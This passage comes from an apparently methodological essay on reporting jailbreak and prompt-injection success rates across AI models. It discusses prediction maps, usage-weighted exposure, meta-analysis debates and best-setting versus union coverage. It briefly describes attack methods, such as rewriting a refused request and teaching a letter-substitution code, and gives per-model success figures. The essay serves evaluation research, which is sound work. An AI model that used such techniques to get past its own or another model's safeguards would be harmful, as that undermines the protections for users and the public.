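With one question, the map beat the overall mean even for a model family that wasn't used to build it, by a wide margin in maths and a narrow one on the medical exam. With 64 maths questions, the map's error was more than twice the Rasch model's, and the combination did worse than the Rasch model alone. Adding information from other families can therefore make a forecast worse once there is enough direct evidence about the new model. The paper doesn't give results for random splits on the same benchmarks, so it doesn't show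 how much random splits overstate the method's accuracy.

The prediction method also assumes that nearby models have similar scores and that the earlier models cover the whole map. The second assumption is doubtful for unusually safe models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-5 and an Inflection model, all with very low attack success rates, formed a small group apart from the other 79 models. An average of neighbours' rates cannot be lower than the lowest rate, so the map alone overestimates the rate of any model that is safer than every earlier model.

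*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested a similar jump on ordinary benchmarks, fitting predictors to weaker models and applying them to the strongest 30%. Scores on a random sample of questions roughly matched the accuracy of one of the more elaborate methods and beat the rest. This is a serious warning, because buyers usually want forecasts for models that are newer and more capable than those already tested.

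New kinds of attack raise the same difficulty as new model families. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), a study of how small changes to questions cause errors, shows what a strict test could look like. The researchers sorted the changes into six families and held out one family of changes at a time, together with every version of the test questions. They treat results across models as a separate quantity to estimate. But they chose which layers of each model to examine from an earlier analysis and didn't repeat that choice within every split, so the test was not fully independent.

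Another obstacle is that old test records seldom cover the same prompts. In one public collection of benchmark results, 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extended the map to compare responses to similar prompts as well as identical ones. With one question per task, this cut the average error from 17.1 to 13.7 points on one set of benchmarks and from 11.6 to 7.0 on another. They also note that if a model's recorded responses contain no information about its score, no method based on them can beat predicting the mean.

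For jailbreaks, the missing test would require no new attacks, because Helm, Liu and Yang already have the responses of all 79 models. They could repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer's models at a time.

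## When is an average the right number, and what should be reported with it?

When testers know nothing about a new model, the mean of the models they have already tested is often the best forecast. Averages are also useful for comparing attacks, because they reduce noise. Suppose one attack works on 36% of requests and another on 30%. With 100 requests for each attack on a single model, the difference has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, so chance could easily hide or reverse it. If the gap is the same on ten models, averaging over them cuts the standard error to 2.1 points. Differences in the models' overall weakness don't distort the comparison, because both attacks are tested on the same ten models.

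The gap between two attacks is rarely the same on every model. If it varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average gap is still 2.1 points for these ten models, but about 5.2 points for models in general. A paper can therefore show that one attack beat another on the ten models it tested without showing that the same attack would win on a different ten.

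Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, show that the usual precision-weighted average is valid even when the true effects differ between studies. It estimates the average effect in a population made by merging the studies' populations. A study's weight depends on its share of that merged population and on how much information each participant provides.

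But that merged population may not interest anyone. In the five-model compliance test described earlier, every model faced 600 attacks, yet weighting by precision would give the models very different weights. If the analyst works in percentages, GPT-4o gets 10% of the weight, because rates near 50% are the noisiest. In log-odds, where rates near 50% are the most precise, it gets 36%. Neither weight reflects how much people use GPT-4o. An analyst who averages over models needs to choose the weights for a reason and state them.

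### Three decisions

A company choosing one model needs that model's own attack success rate, preferably for the kind of attack it expects. Other models' results matter only if the company has run too few attacks on that model to get a reliable rate.

A team choosing attacks for a test needs the spread across models as well as the mean. Suppose attack X works on 40% of requests with each of ten models, while attack Y works on 90% with four of them and 5% with the other six. The averages are 40% and 39%, but only X's is a good forecast for an eleventh model. A team that dropped Y because its average was a point lower would miss a severe weakness in four of the ten models.

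A company that runs several models, or a regulator looking at a whole market, may want to know what share of all attacks would succeed. This is where an average is the right number, if it takes usage into account:

exposure = Σ s_i p_i

Here s_i is model i's share of use and p_i is its attack success rate. In the compliance test, the rate was 10.7% for Claude and averaged 78.7% for the other four models. Suppose Claude handles 80% of the documents and the other four split the rest equally. Exposure is then 0.8 × 10.7% + 0.2 × 78.7% = 24.3%, far below the simple average of 65.1%. If Claude handled only 5% of the documents, exposure would be 75.3%.

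Approximate shares are still useful. If the company knows only that Claude handles between 70% and 90% of the documents, exposure is between 17% and 31%, which is enough to rule out the simple average. The calculation has to use percentages, because averaging the log-odds with the same 80% share and converting back gives 20%, which is not the share of attacks that would succeed.

Medical researchers do something similar when the patients in a trial differ from the people who will receive the treatment. *Causal Meta-Analysis* (2025) describes methods that combine a trial's results with data on the target population and adjust for the differences.

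Usage only approximates where the attacks go. If attackers aimed 60% of their attempts at the four weaker models, 51.5% of attacks would succeed, even with Claude handling most of the documents. Usage weights also make sense only when the attacker can't choose the model. A supplier who hides an injection in a document has to accept whatever model the customer runs. But someone who wants dangerous instructions can try every public chatbot, so the weakest one matters more than any average.

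### The old dispute over combining unlike studies

Researchers have argued about such averages since the early days of meta-analysis. In 1977, Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined nearly 400 studies of psychotherapy and concluded that it works. The psychologist Hans Eysenck objected in *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness* (1978) that most of the studies were poorly designed and that they differed in nearly every important respect.

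Glass and Smith replied in the same issue of the journal that the importance of such differences is an empirical question. They had recorded features such as randomisation and blinding, and found almost no correlation between these and the results. They also compared the problem to testing people. A test must be very reliable to guide decisions about individuals, but a less reliable one is good enough for describing groups, because measurement errors average out.

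Their second argument holds only when errors go in different directions. A judge that catches every successful attack but also counts 10% of failed attacks as successes will measure a true success rate of 20% as 28%. Averaging over a hundred such models would still give 28%. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means*, make the same point about flawed studies in psychology, where they expect most errors to favour results that are easier to publish.

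Their second objection is harder to meet. They argue that asking for the average effect of reminders on behaviour is like asking whether objects are on average light or heavy, because the answer depends on which objects are in the sample. They accept that an average can be informative when the studies use identical methods. Running one attack on ten models with the same requests and the same judge meets that condition, but averaging rates from different papers usually doesn't. Even identical methods don't determine which models should be in the sample.

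In *Meta-Analysis for Medical Decisions* (2019), the economist Charles Manski objects to averages from the decision-maker's point of view. He discusses a review of 134 studies of weight-loss surgery, in which patients lost an average of 61.2% of their excess weight. A random-effects analysis interprets this figure as the mean over a population of possible studies, but doctors make decisions for populations of patients. DerSimonian and Laird, whose formula for τ² appeared earlier, have responded that researchers in most fields lack a true random sample. They think a meta-analysis should summarise what has been learned and measure how much the results differ.

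Manski would instead start with the prediction that someone needs, work out the range each study supports, and report where the ranges overlap. Suppose one test of a model uses a judge that misses some successes, so the true attack success rate must be at least 10%. Another uses a judge that counts some failed attacks as successes, so the rate can be at most 30%. Manski would report 10% to 30%, with no average. His objection to averaging is strong against the mean of a loosely defined population of models, but much weaker against a usage-weighted mean, which starts from a stated population and question, as he recommends.

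Glass still defends combining unlike studies, but puts less emphasis on the mean. In an interview, Glass (2023) says that the effects of teaching methods vary widely around their average, and that the main task is to find out when they are large or small. He thinks meta-analysis has done better in medicine because a dose of a drug is the same everywhere, while "feedback" or "peer tutoring" can mean many things. Jailbreaks have the same problem as tutoring when different papers implement them with different settings, but less so when one team runs them all.

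Current guidance from Deeks and colleagues says that reviewers should combine studies only if they are similar enough for the result to be meaningful. How similar they must be depends on the question, so combining studies of different drugs is reasonable when asking whether the class of drugs works. But when results vary considerably, and especially when they go in opposite directions, quoting an average may mislead, and a review need not include a meta-analysis. By this standard, a report should give the near-zero average effect of an injection's position only alongside the results for individual models, which went in opposite directions.

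*Criticisms of Meta-Analysis* (Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues, 2009) advises shifting the focus from the mean to the spread when the spread is large. With only a few studies there is no good option, because the spread itself is uncertain. Even then, leaving out the average may not help. *When Does it Make Sense to Perform a Meta-Analysis?* (2009), by the same team, notes that readers who see a list of results will summarise it in their heads, often badly. It suggests giving the usual statistics and explaining the limitations. For a table of four models, this means printing the four rates beside their mean.

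### Attackers choose the weakest point

Security researchers also object to averages over attacks because a real attacker will use whatever works best. In the test by Fang and colleagues, the 9.1% average on GPT-OSS-120B is the success rate of an attacker who picks one of the 30 jailbreaks at random. An attacker who knows the best jailbreak succeeds 82% of the time, and an attacker who tries all 30 on every request does at least as well.

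The highest measured rate is biased upwards, because the attack that comes first usually owes its position to chance as well as strength. Suppose ten attacks all have a true success rate of 20%. If a team tries each on 100 requests, the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 26%, and with 30 such attacks it will average about 28%. The team can remove this bias by choosing the best attack on half of the requests and measuring its success rate on the other half. *The Great Pretender* makes a related point about single requests, some of which count as successes only because the attack worked once by chance.

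The maximum also rises legitimately, because trying more attacks uncovers more real weaknesses. Two worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if the testers searched about equally hard.

Some developers report both the share of individual attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt does. Reflection did this when it tested its Beam model with an automated attacker. For cyberattacks, influence operations and prompt injection, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still break most scenarios. For biological and chemical topics, it could break fewer than half. Readers need both figures because the success rate per attempt alone would make the model seem much harder to break than it is, while the share of scenarios broken doesn't show how much work an attacker has to do.

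### Best setting, typical setting and all settings together

The same choice between a mean and a maximum arises within a single attack, because most attacks have adjustable settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two figures to report alongside the best setting's success rate. One is the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

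One figure is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one setting works. The other, Union Coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues call this rule for counting successes "Top-1".

Maple and colleagues tried two attacks on 100 harmful requests. In the first, another model rewrites the request after each refusal. They tested nine settings of this attack, combining three templates with one to three rounds of rewriting. The second attack teaches the target a letter-substitution code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They tested 36 settings of it, varying the number of examples and the number of letters the code leaves unchanged.

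| Attack | Model | Best setting | Mean of settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Letter code | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Letter code | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Letter code | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

In each row, the best setting failed on 18 to 33 requests that another setting broke. A defender who fixed only the requests that the best setting broke would leave those exposed.

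Both figures depend on which settings the researchers include. The one-round settings lower the mean and so raise the VSM, even though an attacker who can run three rounds of rewriting has no reason to stop after one. With only the three-round settings, the VSM falls from 0.43 to 0.14 on Mistral and from 0.31 to 0.11 on Qwen.

A larger problem with the letter-code results is that, by the paper's definition, the best setting on all three models leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request isn't in code. Among the settings that do change letters, the highest success rates are 28% on Mistral, 4% on Qwen and 8% on Llama. The high VSM therefore partly reflects a comparison between readable requests and codes that these small models may not understand. Readers can discover this only because the paper reports the result for every setting, which is a good argument for its main recommendation.

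Maple and colleagues interpret the high Union Coverage as a sign that different templates break different requests, but extra attempts alone could produce much of the same effect. If the three templates succeeded independently at their measured one-round rates, together they would cover 49% of requests on Mistral and 68% on Qwen, close to the actual 48% and 66%. Running one template three times would show how much the variety of templates adds, but the paper doesn't report this test. Each extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to mark a failed attack as a success, which can inflate Union Coverage or any other count over repeated attempts.

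### What to report, and what it costs

A paper can keep its average if it states which models the average covers and how it weights them. Reporting five more items would let readers work out the figure they need.

- Successes and attempts for every pair of model and attack, with the settings. This costs almost nothing, since the testers already have the counts. A test of 13 models and 30 attacks needs a table of 390 results. Publishing the outcome for each request takes a little more work, but lets readers calculate Union Coverage too.

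- The spread between models, with a prediction interval. The calculation takes minutes, but it needs enough models, and each additional one requires a full run, or 3,000 conversations for 30 attacks on 100 requests. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals from about five studies upwards. The paper should also name its formula. The current Cochrane version uses k − 1 degrees of freedom where the earlier example used k − 2, which for three models changes the multiplier from 12.7 to 4.3.

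- The judge's error rates on each model. This is the most expensive item, and Nguyen and colleagues show why it matters, since their three judges put the same attack's success rate anywhere from 2.7% to 96%. If a judge wrongly flags about 10% of failures, measuring that rate to within five points takes about 140 human-labelled failures per model. For 13 models, that is about 30 hours of work at a minute per response. Measuring how many successes the judge misses needs a separate sample of real successes, which are hard to find on a model that rarely fails.

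- The number of attempts allowed. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing several limits before the test, reporting the success rate at each, and stating what happens after an early success. This is free if the testers keep their logs. Continuing after the first success gives a better estimate of the rate per attempt, but 50 attempts at each of 100 requests means 5,000 responses for every pair of model and attack.

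- The moderators that the researchers plan to test, named before they see the results. Writing them down takes an hour or so. The real cost is that a pattern they notice later counts only as a hypothesis, though Deeks and colleagues allow researchers to explore an important property they had overlooked if they say that they added it afterwards. With fewer than ten models, the list should normally be empty.
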